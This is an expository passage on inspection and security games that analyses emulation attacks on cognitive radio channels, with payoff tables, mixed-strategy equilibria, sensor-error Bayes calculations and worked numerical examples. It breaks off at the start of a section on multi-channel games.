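# Security games with a blind attacker and a manager who chooses which channels to monitor

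## How a game between an attacker and a monitoring manager is written down

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. Part of it deals with monitoring, where one party would gain by breaking a rule and another, unable to look everywhere, has to decide where or when to look. The mathematician Melvin Dresher proposed the first such model, and the models that developed from it are called inspection games. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes the standard players as an inspector with limited resources and an inspectee with legal obligations and an incentive to violate them. Security games are a newer, related type in which an attacker picks one of several targets and a defender has too few guards to cover them all. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) reports that Los Angeles airport and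 the US Federal Air Marshals have planned patrols with software built on such games.

In one branch of this family both sides see very little. The attacker, who decides whether and where to attack, acts blind. The manager, who decides what to monitor, starts from the reading of a sensor that makes mistakes. The attacker may be a radio user who imitates a licensed transmitter so that others leave the channel, or an intruder working through a company's computers. (Many papers call the manager the defender or the inspector.)

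### Players, actions and payoffs

Writing down a game means listing the players, what each can do, and each player's payoff for every possible result. A payoff is a number, not necessarily an amount of money, that is higher for results the player likes better. Bonanno (2015), in the open textbook *Game Theory*, complains that even game theorists tend to assume players are selfish and greedy when nothing in the situation supports that assumption. A payoff table is a guess about the players' motives, and everything calculated from it depends on that guess.

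The smallest game of this kind has one target and no sensor. The attacker either attacks or stays out, and the manager either carries out surveillance, a check that identifies any attacker present, or does not. Suppose that an attack costs the attacker 0.2 ($C_A$), that using the seized target earns it 1 ($G_A$), and that an attacker who is caught loses 2 ($P$) and cannot use the target. Surveillance costs the manager 0.1 ($C_S$), and a catch earns it 1 ($G_S$). These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The payoffs have the same form as those for a radio channel in *Mitigating primary emulation attacks in multi-channel cognitive radio networks* (Ta, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, 2016), in the special case where the licensed user is certain to be absent.

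| Manager's payoff; attacker's payoff | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| No surveillance | 0; 0 | 0; 0.8 |
| Surveillance | −0.1; 0 | 0.9; −2.2 |

One entry in the table looks odd because the manager gets 0 when an attack goes unwatched, as if nothing had happened. The manager is rewarded for catching attackers but not penalized for missing them. As shown below, this matters less than one might think, at least for how often the manager looks.

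### Why neither player can settle on one action

A pure strategy specifies one action for every situation in which the player might have to move. Here each player moves once, without observing anything first, so a pure strategy is an action. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given strategy of the opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

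No cell of the table passes that test. If the attacker stays out and the manager does not monitor, the attacker gains by attacking (0.8 instead of 0). If the attacker attacks, the manager gains by monitoring (0.9 instead of 0). If the manager monitors, the attacker does better to stay out (0 instead of −2.2). Once the attacker stays out, the manager loses 0.1 by monitoring and so stops, which returns both players to where they started. This cycle requires only that an unmonitored attack is profitable and that a catch is worth more to the manager than monitoring costs. If monitoring cost more than a catch earned, the manager would never monitor and the attacker would always attack, which would be an equilibrium in pure strategies.

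Letting the players randomise solves this problem. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. For example, the manager might roll a die each morning and check the target on a six. Players then compare expected payoffs, which are averages of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium when mixed strategies are allowed. For the simple inspection game, *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) reports that the equilibrium is unique and that both players mix in it, so violations and inspections both continue.

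A player who mixes two actions in equilibrium must expect the same payoff from both, because if one had a higher expected payoff, the player would always choose it. So we can find the equilibrium by writing down each action's expected payoff and setting the two equal.

Let $a$ be the probability of an attack and $s$ the probability of surveillance. The manager gets 0 if it does not look. If it looks, it pays $C_S$ for certain and earns $G_S$ with probability $a$. It is indifferent when

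$$aG_S - C_S = 0, \qquad a = \frac{C_S}{G_S} = \frac{0.1}{1} = 10\%.$$

The attacker gets 0 by staying out. If it attacks, it pays $C_A$, gains $G_A$ when the manager is not looking and loses $P$ when it is. It is indifferent when

$$-C_A + (1-s)G_A - sP = 0, \qquad s = \frac{G_A - C_A}{G_A + P} = \frac{0.8}{3} \approx 26.7\%.$$

With these probabilities, a successful attack occurs about 7.3% of the time and a failed attack about 2.7% of the time. The manager finds no attacker in nine out of ten surveillances. Both players' expected payoffs are exactly zero.

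In a mixed equilibrium, the actions a player mixes between must have equal payoffs, but in larger games this condition is not sufficient. Bonanno gives an example in which two actions each give a player a payoff of 1.5, while an unused third action gives a payoff of 2. This can't happen in the two-by-two game because each player has only two actions.

Each player's probability is chosen to make the other player indifferent, so it depends only on the other player's payoffs. Doubling the attacker's penalty from 2 to 4 leaves the probability of attack at 10% but lowers the probability of surveillance from 26.7% to 16%. Halving the manager's cost of surveillance leaves the probability of surveillance unchanged but lowers the probability of attack from 10% to 5%.

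Now suppose that an unmonitored attack does the manager harm worth 1, and that monitoring prevents this harm. The manager is then indifferent at an attack probability of 0.1/2, or 5%, and still monitors 26.7% of the time. In equilibrium, a manager with more to lose suffers fewer attacks but does not monitor more often.

*A quantum extension to inspection game* (2015) sets out a workplace version of Dresher's game with the same structure. A worker earns a wage $w$, and working reduces his payoff by $g$. The employer pays $h$ to inspect, and withholds the wage if it finds him shirking. In equilibrium the employer inspects with probability $g/w$ and the worker shirks with probability $h/w$. Neither probability depends on the value of the work to the employer.

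In equilibrium the manager looks 26.7% of the time, but it has no positive reason to choose that rate, since always looking and never looking would give it the same expected payoff. Bonanno acknowledges that the only purpose of randomising is to keep the other player indifferent. If the manager moved away from 26.7%, the attacker would respond. At 20%, an attack is worth 0.2 on average, so an attacker who expected that rate would always attack. At 30%, an attack loses 0.1 on average, so the attacker would stay away and the manager would spend resources on checks that find nothing. Neither of these pressures operates at the equilibrium, but the equilibrium does not describe how two real opponents would get there.

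### The game tree and what the attacker cannot see

A table leaves out the order of events and who knows what. Game theorists draw a tree to show both. The tree starts at a single point, or node, where one player moves. Each available action is a branch to another node, where another player may move, and the payoffs are written at the ends of the last branches.

An information set is a group of a player's nodes in the game tree that the player cannot tell apart. Bonanno's example is a monitoring game with a blind attacker. To discourage copying, a professor prints an exam on white and pink paper and gives neighbours different colours. The two versions may differ, or the professor may be bluffing to save effort. A student who has not studied then decides whether to copy from a neighbour who is a good student. If he copies, he gets an A if the versions are identical and an F if they differ,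 because the copied answers give him away. The student has one node after each of the professor's choices, and both nodes are in a single information set. He must have the same actions at both, since otherwise he could tell the nodes apart by his options. He must also make the same choice at both, so he cannot adopt the strategy of copying only if the versions are identical.

The two-by-two game has the same tree. Either player can come first in the drawing, as long as the second player's nodes lie in one information set. In game theory, "simultaneous" means only that neither player knows the other's move when choosing its own.

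Neither the attacker nor the manager controls some events in the tree, such as whether a radio channel's licensed user transmits or whether a sensor errs. Game theorists assign these events to a fictitious player called Nature or Chance, which has fixed probabilities and no payoffs. Including chance moves in the tree lets us separate three things that an attacker may fail to see.

First, a blind attacker may not know the true state of the target, which on a radio channel is whether the licensed user is present. Ta and colleagues use "blind" only in this sense. Their attacker cannot listen for the real signal while transmitting its imitation, so it may waste an attack on a channel that is already occupied. In the game tree, chance moves first and the attacker's two nodes share an information set.

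The attacker may also be blind to the sensor's reading. An attacker who must act before the sensor reports cannot see an alarm and withdraw before anyone investigates, so it has to weigh in advance all the readings its attack might produce.

In the small table, the attacker does worse because it cannot see the manager's choice. If it could see whether the manager was looking before it decided, it would attack exactly when the manager was not. Surveillance would then never catch anyone, so the manager would save its 0.1 by never looking, and the attacker would collect 0.8 every time, compared with an average of zero when it cannot see. If instead the manager could see an attack before deciding whether to look, it would check every one, so the attacker would stay out.

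The attacker can know how often the manager monitors without seeing its choice on a given day. In the equilibrium above, the attacker correctly expects surveillance 26.7% of the time. If the manager publicly commits to a frequency before the attacker moves, the game is a different one. Korzhyk and colleagues think the simultaneous model may fit better where attackers act without paying for information about the defence, especially when the security measures are hard to observe, as with undercover officers.

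### When a player does not know which game it is in

All of these are cases of imperfect information, in which a player must move without knowing some earlier move made by a player or by chance. In a case of incomplete information, a player does not know the game itself, for instance what the opponent wants or can do. In Bonanno's example, a man says that you owe him money and threatens to sue. Whether to pay depends on whether he is tough and would sue or soft and would drop the matter, and you do not know which.

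The economist John Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, set out a theory for players who are uncertain about important parameters of their game. He added a chance move at the start of the game tree. Chance draws the opponent's type, and the opponent sees the draw but the other player does not. Everyone knows this larger game, so uncertainty about the game has become uncertainty about an earlier move.

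In a variant of the two-by-two game, only half of all potential attackers gain 1 from a seized target. The other half gain 0.1, which is less than the cost of an attack, so they never attack. The manager cannot tell the two kinds apart. It is still indifferent between its two options when the overall chance of an attack is 10%, so in equilibrium the attackers who gain 1 attack 20% of the time. This variant assumes that both players know the fifty-fifty split and agree on it.

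Ta and colleagues describe their radio game as having both incomplete and imperfect information because the manager observes the attacker's action only through the sensing results. By Bonanno's definitions, that reason supports only "imperfect". A stronger argument for "incomplete" is that the licensed user's presence determines what a seized channel is worth, but a chance move with a known probability already accounts for that presence.

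Both players are usually still assumed to know all the payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues call this assumption at best an approximation of the truth. In a simultaneous game, the attacker needs to know what the manager wants, and they regard this requirement as hard to justify in practice. The 10% above, for example, is a ratio of two of the manager's private numbers, so an outsider would have to know both to calculate it.

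### Plans for more than one situation

A manager with a sensor can respond differently to different readings, so it has more than one information set. In a game with one channel, chance decides whether the licensed user is present, the attacker attacks or not, and the sensor reports the channel busy or free. The manager therefore moves at one of eight nodes. It can distinguish them only by the sensor's reading, so they form two information sets of four nodes, one for each reading.

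A player can randomise in two ways. With a mixed strategy, the player randomly draws one complete plan at the start, such as "look if the sensor reads busy, do nothing if it reads free", and follows it. With a behaviour strategy, the player randomises on reaching each information set, using separate probabilities for each. If there are two possible actions after each of ten readings, there are 1,024 complete plans, so a mixed strategy takes 1,023 numbers to specify, while a behaviour strategy takes only ten.

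Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that if a player has perfect recall, meaning that it never forgets what it once knew or did, then for every mixed strategy some behaviour strategy reaches each point of the tree with the same probabilities. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) states that this equivalence holds for every mixed strategy if and only if the game has perfect recall.

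A monitoring team can easily lose perfect recall, for example when the night shift never hears what the day shift did. Suppose both shifts should watch the same channel, with an even chance that it is channel 1 or channel 2. The team can achieve this by tossing one coin before the day begins and having both shifts follow the result. If each shift tosses its own coin, their choices match only half the time, and no other pair of separate probabilities reproduces the single toss. Bonanno's counterexample for a forgetful player has the same form.

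### What an alarm is worth

A sensor can raise a false alarm or miss a signal. The false-alarm probability, $P_f$, is the probability that it reports a signal when none is present. The detection probability, $P_d$, is the probability that it reports a signal when one is present, so it misses a signal with probability $1 - P_d$.

Neither number is the one that the manager needs after an alarm, which is the probability that somebody is attacking. Bayes' rule supplies it. Let $a$ again be the probability of an attack, $p_A$ the chance of an alarm when there is an attack and $p_N$ the chance of one when there is not. Then

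$$\Pr(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{a\,p_A}{a\,p_A + (1-a)\,p_N}.$$

If only an attacker ever sends a signal, $p_A$ equals $P_d$ and $p_N$ equals $P_f$. On a radio channel, the licensed user also sets off the sensor, and Ta and colleagues assume that the sensor cannot distinguish the licensed user's signal from the attacker's imitation of it. So $p_N$ can be large even with an excellent sensor.

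In the simple case, the sensor detects 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 10% of the periods without one. If the attack probability is 10%, about 100 of 1,000 periods contain an attack, and the sensor catches 90 of them. The other 900 periods produce 90 false alarms, so half of all alarms indicate an attack. If the attack probability is 1%, the same sensor produces 9 true alarms and 99 false ones, and only 8.3% of alarms indicate an attack.

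The attack rate $a$ is given in an ordinary detection problem, but in a game the attacker chooses it, knowing that the manager will reason in this way. Suppose the payoffs are those of the two-by-two game, and an intruder profits whenever the manager fails to catch it. The manager checks only if the chance of finding an attacker is at least 10%. At the old attack rate of 10%, every alarm would be well worth checking, so the manager would check them all and no intruder would attack. At 1%, no alarm would be worth checking. The manager is indifferent between checking and ignoring an alarm when the attack rate is 1 in 82, or about 1.2%. The intruder is indifferent between attacking and staying away when the manager checks just under 30% of alarms.

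## One radio channel: sensing errors, payoffs and the equilibrium by hand

Governments license much of the radio spectrum to particular users, such as broadcasters and armed forces, and many of these users are silent part of the time. Spectrum sharing lets others transmit on a licensed channel during these silences if they leave when the licensed user returns. Engineers call a radio that can find and use these gaps a cognitive radio.

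Sharing works only if the other users know when the channel is free. A network can look this up in a database or measure the channel itself, and Ta and colleagues describe measurement as cheaper and more flexible. In the United States, sensors protect naval radar in the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) band, around 3.5 GHz. *Radar Detection in the CBRS Band* (2026) explains that the Federal Communications Commission created three levels of access there, with government users at the top. The sensors, many of which face the ocean, report any radar signal to a central system that decides who may use which frequency and when. They must detect radar with a probability of at least 99%.

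Anyone who can produce a convincing radar signal can therefore clear a channel. *IU-GUARD* (2026) lists spoofing, jamming and physical tampering among the weaknesses of these coastal sensors. Licensed users could instead report their own activity, which would make the sensors unnecessary. But an intruder who got into the database of reports could infer mission schedules, so a navy might reasonably prefer the sensors.

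### The emulation attack

In an emulation attack, a radio user imitates the licensed user's signal while the sensor is measuring. The sensor correctly detects a signal, so it reports the channel as disallowed. Everyone else then stays off the channel, and the attacker can have it to itself. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) groups this attack with jamming as an attack on what the sensors observe, separate from attacks on the sensors themselves or on their reports.

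Tan and colleagues had already treated the attack as a game in *Primary user emulation attack in dynamic spectrum access networks* (2012). The defender is an ordinary user of the shared channel who plays over many stages and updates a belief about whether the licensed user is active. In simulations, the defender earned more with this updating than under the other models and was less likely to overlook the licensed user.

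In *Attack and surveillance strategies for selfish primary user emulator* (2014), Nguyen-Thanh, Ciblat, Pham and Nguyen made a network manager the defender instead. Their game relies on the fact that a selfish attacker wants the channel in order to send data, and must reveal its identity to do so. In the version that Ta and colleagues describe, every data frame has a fixed format that includes identifying information such as the device's hardware address. The attacker can therefore pass for the licensed user during sensing, but not while it is sending data.

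### Sensing, surveillance and data

The network divides time into frames, each with the same sequence of steps. The sensor first measures the channel, and to attack, an attacker has to send its imitation during this measurement. The sensor then reports the channel as allowed or disallowed. If the channel is allowed, any attack has failed and the manager has nothing to check. If it is disallowed, the manager can carry out surveillance by reading the traffic at the start of the data period to identify whoever is transmitting. The rest of the frame is for data.

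The attacker is therefore blind in all three senses. It can't listen for the licensed user while transmitting, and it acts before the sensor takes its reading and the manager decides.

Whether the attacker is blind to the licensed user depends on the licensed user's behaviour as well as the attacker's radio. An attacker can listen in one frame and attack in the next. If the licensed user is a television station that broadcasts all evening, listening first gives the attacker nearly everything it needs. The game assumes that all the attacker knows about the licensed user is the long-run probability that it is active. This assumption suits a user who starts and stops transmitting unpredictably from frame to frame.

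### What the sensor reports with and without an attack

Let $\pi$ be the probability that the licensed user is active in a given frame. Without an attack, the sensor can report the channel as disallowed for two reasons: it has detected the licensed user, or it has raised a false alarm on an empty channel. The probability of a disallowed reading is then

$$p_N = \pi P_d + (1-\pi)P_f.$$

During an attack, the channel always carries at least one signal. If the sensor detects the imitation signal as reliably as the real one, and detects the two together no more reliably than either alone, then the probability of a disallowed reading is $p_A = P_d$.

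The attacker also needs the channel to be free. Write $\rho_A$ for the probability that the licensed user is absent, given an attack and a disallowed reading. Bayes' rule gives

$$\rho_A = \frac{(1-\pi)P_d}{p_A},$$

which equals $1-\pi$ when $p_A = P_d$. The product $p_A\rho_A = (1-\pi)P_d$ is the probability that an attack produces a usable channel, one that everybody else avoids and that is in fact empty.

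Unlike an intruder in a computer network, which profits when the sensor misses it, an emulation attacker therefore needs the sensor to detect it. If the sensor misses it, the channel stays open to everyone and the attacker has wasted its effort.

### The payoff table

Ta and colleagues give the payoffs for each channel. In the table below, the manager's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Reading | Manager's action | No attack | Attack |
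|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed | No surveillance | $0;\ 0$ | $0;\ -C_A+\rho_A G_A$ |
| Disallowed | Surveillance | $-C_S;\ 0$ | $-C_S+\rho_A G_S;\ -C_A-\rho_A P$ |
| Allowed | No surveillance | $0;\ 0$ | $0;\ -C_A$ |

In the first row, the manager leaves a disallowed channel alone and gets nothing in every case. An attacker uses up $C_A$ on its imitation signal and gains the use of the channel, worth $G_A$, if the licensed user is absent, which happens with probability $\rho_A$. The cell therefore contains the attacker's average payoff, $\rho_A G_A - C_A$.

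In the second row, the check reduces the manager's payoff by $C_S$. If there was an attack and the channel is really free, the manager earns the capture gain $G_S$ and the attacker loses the penalty $P$. If the licensed user is actually present, neither applies, because the attacker can't send data on an occupied channel and the manager can identify it only from its data. The attacker then loses only the cost of its signal.

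The third row covers the attack that the sensor misses. The attacker has paid $C_A$ and has nothing to show for it.

As in the two-by-two game, the manager loses nothing from a successful attack, but $G_S$ can include the value of any harm that surveillance prevents.

### Solving for the two probabilities

The attacker chooses the probability $a$ of attacking, and the manager chooses the probability $s$ of carrying out surveillance after a disallowed reading.

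Staying out gives the attacker 0. An attack costs $C_A$ for certain, and with probability $p_A\rho_A$ it produces a usable channel, on which the attacker gains $G_A$ if nobody checks and loses $P$ if the manager does. The attacker is indifferent when

$$-C_A + p_A\rho_A\big[(1-s)G_A - sP\big] = 0.$$

Dividing by $p_A\rho_A$ and collecting the terms in $s$ gives

$$s^* = \frac{G_A - \dfrac{C_A}{p_A\rho_A}}{G_A+P}.$$

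This is the formula from the two-by-two game, with the cost of an attack replaced by $C_A/(p_A\rho_A)$, the average cost of obtaining one usable channel, including the cost of failed attacks.

The manager moves after seeing a disallowed reading, so it has to ask how likely an attack is given that reading. The probability of an attack together with a disallowed reading is $a\,p_A$, and the probability of no attack together with a disallowed reading is $(1-a)p_N$. Surveillance earns $G_S$ only when there was an attack and the channel is free. The manager is indifferent when

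$$\frac{a\,p_A}{a\,p_A+(1-a)p_N}\;\rho_A G_S = C_S.$$

Multiplying out and solving for $a$ gives

$$a^* = \frac{C_S\,p_N}{p_A\rho_A G_S - C_S\,p_A + C_S\,p_N}.$$

These formulas hold only if both players can gain on average by acting. If $p_A\rho_A G_A$ is less than $C_A$, attacking lowers the attacker's expected payoff even when the manager never checks, so the attacker stays out and the manager has no reason to check. If $\rho_A G_S$ is less than $C_S$, checking lowers the manager's expected payoff even when an attack is certain. The manager then never checks, and the attacker attacks in every frame as long as $p_A\rho_A G_A$ exceeds $C_A$.

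When both players have something to gain, both must mix, as in the two-by-two game. Each indifference equation then has one solution. Ta and colleagues also state that the single-channel game has a unique equilibrium.

### A worked example

Suppose, as Ta and colleagues do for one of their channels, that the licensed user is active in 20% of frames and the sensor has a false-alarm probability of 0.1. They also assume that the licensed signal reaches the sensor with a tenth of the noise power and that the sensor takes 1,500 samples. If the samples are real-valued, a standard approximation gives a detection probability of about 0.91, which rounds to 0.9. An attack costs 0.2 and surveillance costs 0.1, as in their paper. The gains $G_A$ and $G_S$ are both 1 and the penalty is 2, as in the two-by-two game.

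Without an attack, the sensor reports the channel as disallowed with probability

$$p_N = 0.2\times 0.9 + 0.8\times 0.1 = 0.26.$$

With an attack, $p_A = 0.9$ and $\rho_A = 0.8$, so 72% of attacks produce a usable channel. The equilibrium probabilities are

$$s^* = \frac{1-0.2/0.72}{3} \approx 24.1\%, \qquad a^* = \frac{0.1\times 0.26}{0.72-0.09+0.026} \approx 4.0\%.$$

In 1,000 frames, the attacker attacks about 40 times. Eight of these attacks hit a channel that the licensed user already occupies, and the sensor misses another three. The manager catches the attacker about seven times. The other 22 attacks succeed.

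The manager sees about 285 disallowed readings in the same 1,000 frames. The licensed user alone causes 173 of them, noise on an empty channel causes 77, and the rest come from frames with an attack. The manager checks 69 readings and finds an attacker to punish in seven, or about one in ten. The payoffs determine this rate, because surveillance costs 0.1 and catching an attacker gains 1, so the manager breaks even when one check in ten catches an attacker. Both players' expected payoffs are zero.

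The weakest assumption in this arithmetic is that two overlapping signals are no easier to detect than one, but it has little effect on the result. If the sensor always detected overlapping signals, the probability of attack would rise from 3.96% to 3.98%, and the probability of surveillance would stay the same because $s^*$ depends only on the product $p_A\rho_A$.

How busy the licensed user is matters far more. The following table keeps the other numbers and changes only $\pi$.

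| Licensed user active | Disallowed readings without an attack | Probability of attack | Surveillance after a disallowed reading | Successful attacks per 1,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1.2% | 25.9% | 8 |
| 20% | 26% | 4.0% | 24.1% | 22 |
| 50% | 50% | 12.2% | 18.5% | 45 |
| 70% | 66% | 26.8% | 8.6% | 66 |
| 80% | 74% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

When the licensed user keeps a channel busy, most disallowed readings are not caused by attacks, so the attacker can attack more often before checking becomes worthwhile for the manager. An attack on a busy channel is also less likely to gain anything, so the manager needs less surveillance to keep the attacker indifferent between attacking and not attacking. Both effects grow until the licensed user is active about 78% of the time. Beyond that point, a blind attack has a negative expected payoff, and attacks stop.

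The stop is sudden because the model has a single attacker with a single cost. With many attackers whose costs differ, the decline would be gradual. *Surveillance Strategies Against Primary User Emulation Attack in Cognitive Radio Networks* (2015), the longer study by Nguyen-Thanh, Ciblat, Pham and Nguyen, also reports that the equilibrium depends strongly on how much spectrum is available.

### A heavier penalty does not reduce attacks

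As in the two-by-two game, the penalty $P$ appears in $s^*$ but not in $a^*$. Doubling it from 2 to 4 lowers surveillance from 24.1% to 14.4% of disallowed readings and leaves the probability of attack at 4.0%. Because the manager catches fewer attackers, successful attacks rise from about 22 to about 24 per 1,000 frames. With a penalty of 10, they would rise to about 27.

The result depends on how the manager reacts to the doubled penalty. If it kept checking 24.1% of disallowed readings, the attacker would stay away, but because both players choose simultaneously, the manager cannot commit to checks that would catch nobody.

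Ta and colleagues nevertheless conclude that networks should set a high penalty to reduce the influence of emulation attacks. Their numerical study makes the manager's capture gain proportional to the penalty, $G_S = k_b P$, and they call the ratio $k_b$ the network demand. Raising the penalty at a fixed $k_b$ therefore also raises the capture gain. In the worked example, where $k_b$ is 0.5, doubling the penalty at that ratio lowers the probability of attack from 4.0% to 1.9%, entirely because $G_S$ doubles too.

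So the advice is good only where the attacker's penalty is linked to the manager's gain from a catch, as it would be if the penalty were a fine that the manager kept. The link is weaker for the penalties that Ta and colleagues suggest, cutting the attacker off from the network or limiting its bandwidth, although keeping a known attacker out for longer may well be worth something to the network. A manager that wants fewer attacks should change its own payoffs, by lowering the surveillance cost $C_S$ or making catches more valuable to whoever does the checking. Halving $C_S$ to 0.05 lowers the probability of attack from 4.0% to 1.9%.

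The 2014 paper reports that network demand and the penalty factor both strongly influence the equilibrium. This is consistent with the formulas, because the penalty strongly affects surveillance at equilibrium even when it doesn't affect attacks.

### What the attacker would gain by seeing the licensed user

Suppose now that the attacker knows whether the licensed user is active before it decides, but still can't see the sensor's reading or the manager's choice. It never attacks an occupied channel, since it would pay $C_A$ for nothing. On a free channel, its attack produces a disallowed reading with probability $P_d$, so it is indifferent when

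$$s = \frac{G_A - C_A/P_d}{G_A+P} = \frac{1-0.2/0.9}{3} \approx 25.9\%.$$

To deter a sighted attacker, the manager has to check slightly more often than the 24.1% that deters a blind one, because a sighted attacker wastes no effort on occupied channels.

Let $b$ be the probability that the sighted attacker attacks a free channel. The manager's break-even condition is now

$$(1-\pi)\,b\,P_d\,G_S = C_S\big[\pi P_d + (1-\pi)\big(bP_d + (1-b)P_f\big)\big],$$

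where the bracket on the right is the total probability of a disallowed reading. The solution is $b \approx 4.0\%$, the same figure as for the blind attacker. The reason is that the blind attacker's extra attacks, the ones on occupied channels, make no difference to the manager. They don't change the sensor's reading, which the licensed user's own signal would produce just as often, and surveillance can't catch them. (If two signals together are easier to detect than one, the match is only approximate.)

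In this equilibrium, the attacker's expected payoff is zero with or without sight, because the manager's extra surveillance cancels the advantage. With sight, successful attacks fall slightly, from 21.7 to 21.1 per 1,000 frames. If the manager instead keeps surveillance at 24.1%, the sighted attacker can attack whenever the channel is free and earn 0.04 per frame on average. This gain equals the cost of the attacks it no longer wastes ($\pi C_A = 0.2 \times 0.2$).

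The assumption that the attacker is blind matters on busy channels. When the licensed user is active 80% of the time, a blind attacker never attacks, while a sighted one attacks 45% of the free frames and succeeds about 60 times in 1,000 frames. Blindness therefore provides most of the protection on such channels, and a manager who wrongly assumed it would not monitor them at all.

Recent work does model attackers who can observe the channel. *Integrated energy optimization and emulation attack mitigation technique for CRSN* (Abilasha and Karthikeyan, 2025) studies networks of small battery-powered sensors that share licensed channels. In its simulations, the channel is always either free, in use by the licensed user, or in use by an attacker while the licensed user is absent. The attacker watches the licensed user, starts transmitting when that user stops, and leaves when it returns, sometimes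 in the middle of a sensing period.

To leave at the right moment, such an attacker must notice the licensed user's return while it is itself transmitting, which Ta and colleagues assume it can't do. A second receiver placed far enough from the transmitter might make this possible, at some extra cost. The simulations assume a sighted attacker, so they don't test which assumption better describes real attackers. Since an attacker might be able to buy the necessary equipment, a cautious manager of a busy channel should probably plan for a sighted one.

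### Whether the sensor can tell an imitation from the real signal

The game also assumes that the sensor can't distinguish the attacker's imitation from the licensed user's signal. If it could, a disallowed reading would no longer cover both innocent and suspicious cases.

Even a mediocre test for imitations would change the equilibrium far more than any increase in the penalty. Suppose a second test examines every disallowed reading and flags 80% of those caused by an attack and 10% of the others (these rates are invented). The manager now checks only flagged readings, and breaks even when the probability of attack is about 0.5%, down from 4.0%. The manager checks about 30% of the flagged readings, or nine per 1,000 frames instead of 69.

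Tests of this kind exist, but Ta and colleagues dismiss the ones they cite as too specialised. One requires knowing where the transmitters are, and another relies on a peculiarity of the FM signals from wireless microphones. *Adaptive frequency-domain CFAR for robust spectrum sensing under jamming and administrator-controlled counter-access*, an April 2026 article on detectors that adapt to changing noise, gives a hypothetical example consistent with their assumption, in which a hostile drone transmits inside a licensed user's band with a signal indistinguishable from the real one.

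Jeyaseelan, Velmurugan and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Harmonic Trust Spectrum Modeling for Cognitive Radio Intrusion Detection*. They compute features of a radio signal, such as how irregular its spectrum is, and train a classifier to separate legitimate users from emulation attackers. They report clear differences, with attackers showing less stable spectra. But they generated the attack signals in software and designed them to mimic legitimate transmissions "while introducing controlled spectral distortions and power fluctuations". They attribute the broader spectrum of the attack signals to added noise. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how well the classifier would detect an attacker who avoids such distortions.

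Another of their datasets, more relevant to the assumption, contains recordings from several real radios of the same model, each with small hardware imperfections that mark its signal. Imperfections like these could reveal an imitator even when it copies the signal format perfectly, if the manager has recordings of the genuine transmitter to compare with.

Abilasha and Karthikeyan use timing instead. Their network compares the pattern of transmissions and silences with the licensed user's known habits, assuming that an attacker cannot imitate them perfectly. This seems plausible for an attacker that transmits only in the gaps, since its pattern is then nearly the opposite of the licensed user's. But the comparison requires observations over many frames, and the single-channel game treats each frame separately. Adding a history would give the manager more information sets and the attacker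 a reason to attack in ways that keep its record ordinary.

None of this work shows that sensors in the field can reliably tell a careful imitation from the original, but it suggests that the manager does worst when the two are completely indistinguishable. If so, the 4.0% is better read as an upper figure, for a manager that has no second test.

### An attacker who only wants to block the channel

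Researchers call attackers malicious if they want to keep others off the channel but have no use for it themselves, unlike the selfish attackers described so far. Ta and colleagues compare a malicious emulation attack to jamming.

Surveillance cannot deter such an attacker. It sends its imitation signal during sensing and then stops transmitting, so the manager has no data traffic from which to identify and penalize it. Suppose that blocking a free channel is worth 1 to the attacker. With the other numbers from the worked example, each attack earns $0.72 - 0.2 = 0.52$ on average, whatever the value of $s$. The attacker therefore attacks in every frame, and the manager does not monitor, because monitoring has a cost and can never catch the attacker.

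A blocked channel is empty, so if the network measures it again, it may find the channel free and use it after all. *Extra-sensing game for malicious primary user emulator attack in cognitive radio network*, a 2015 conference paper, proposes that the network make this second measurement only some of the time. The attacker may attack the second measurement too. The paper treats the contest as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and obtains the equilibrium in closed form. It reports that the equilibrium depends strongly on a benefit ratio and on the probability that the channel is available.

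A much simplified game shows why neither side would settle on one action. Its payoffs are invented, not taken from the 2015 paper. The attacker has already attacked the first measurement, and the sensor has reported the channel as disallowed, so the channel is free with probability 0.8. A second measurement makes no errors but lowers the network's payoff by 0.1. Recovering a free channel raises the network's payoff by 1 and lowers the attacker's by 1. A second imitation signal lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.2. Each player chooses without knowing the other's choice.

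If the attacker never repeated its attack, the network would always measure again, but then the attacker would always repeat. Let $e$ be the probability of a second measurement and $r$ the probability of a second attack. The network breaks even on a second measurement when $0.8(1-r) = 0.1$, so $r$ is 87.5%. The attacker breaks even on a second attack when $0.8e = 0.2$, so $e$ is 25%.

At those rates the network recovers the channel after only 2.5% of successful first attacks. The second measurement mainly raises the attacker's costs, because the attacker now has to transmit twice in most frames to block the channel once. Whether that deters it depends on how much a blocked channel is worth to it. In this example, the sensor reports the channel as disallowed after 90% of first attacks, and the attacker then sends a second signal 87.5% of the time. This raises the expected cost per attack from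 0.2 to about 0.36, which is still well below the 0.72 that an attack brings in, so the attacker is not deterred. Because a second measurement carries no penalty, it is a weaker defence against a determined blocker with low attack costs than surveillance is against a selfish attacker.

The 2015 study by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also considers a mixed attacker, whose aims lie between using the channel and obstructing the network. It uses surveillance against the selfish attacker and extra sensing against the malicious one, and finds that the equilibrium depends strongly on which type the manager faces. In practice, a manager who sees a disallowed reading won't know the attacker's type. A surveillance check can help a little, because if it finds nobody transmitting, the reading was either a false alarm or caused by a blocker.

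## Several channels and too few checks: strategy sets and expected payoffs

Most shared networks work on several channels at once. An attacker with a software-defined radio, which generates signals with a program instead of fixed circuits, can imitate licensed users on more than one channel. Ta and colleagues argue that checking the suspicious channels one after another takes too long, so in their multi-channel game the manager picks a few channels and checks only those.

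The game has $N$ channels. In each frame the attacker can attack at most $M$ of them and the manager can check at most $L$. The order of events is the same as in the one-channel game, and the attacker is blind in the same three ways.

### What each player can choose

The attacker chooses a set of channels to attack, which may be empty. The number of choices is

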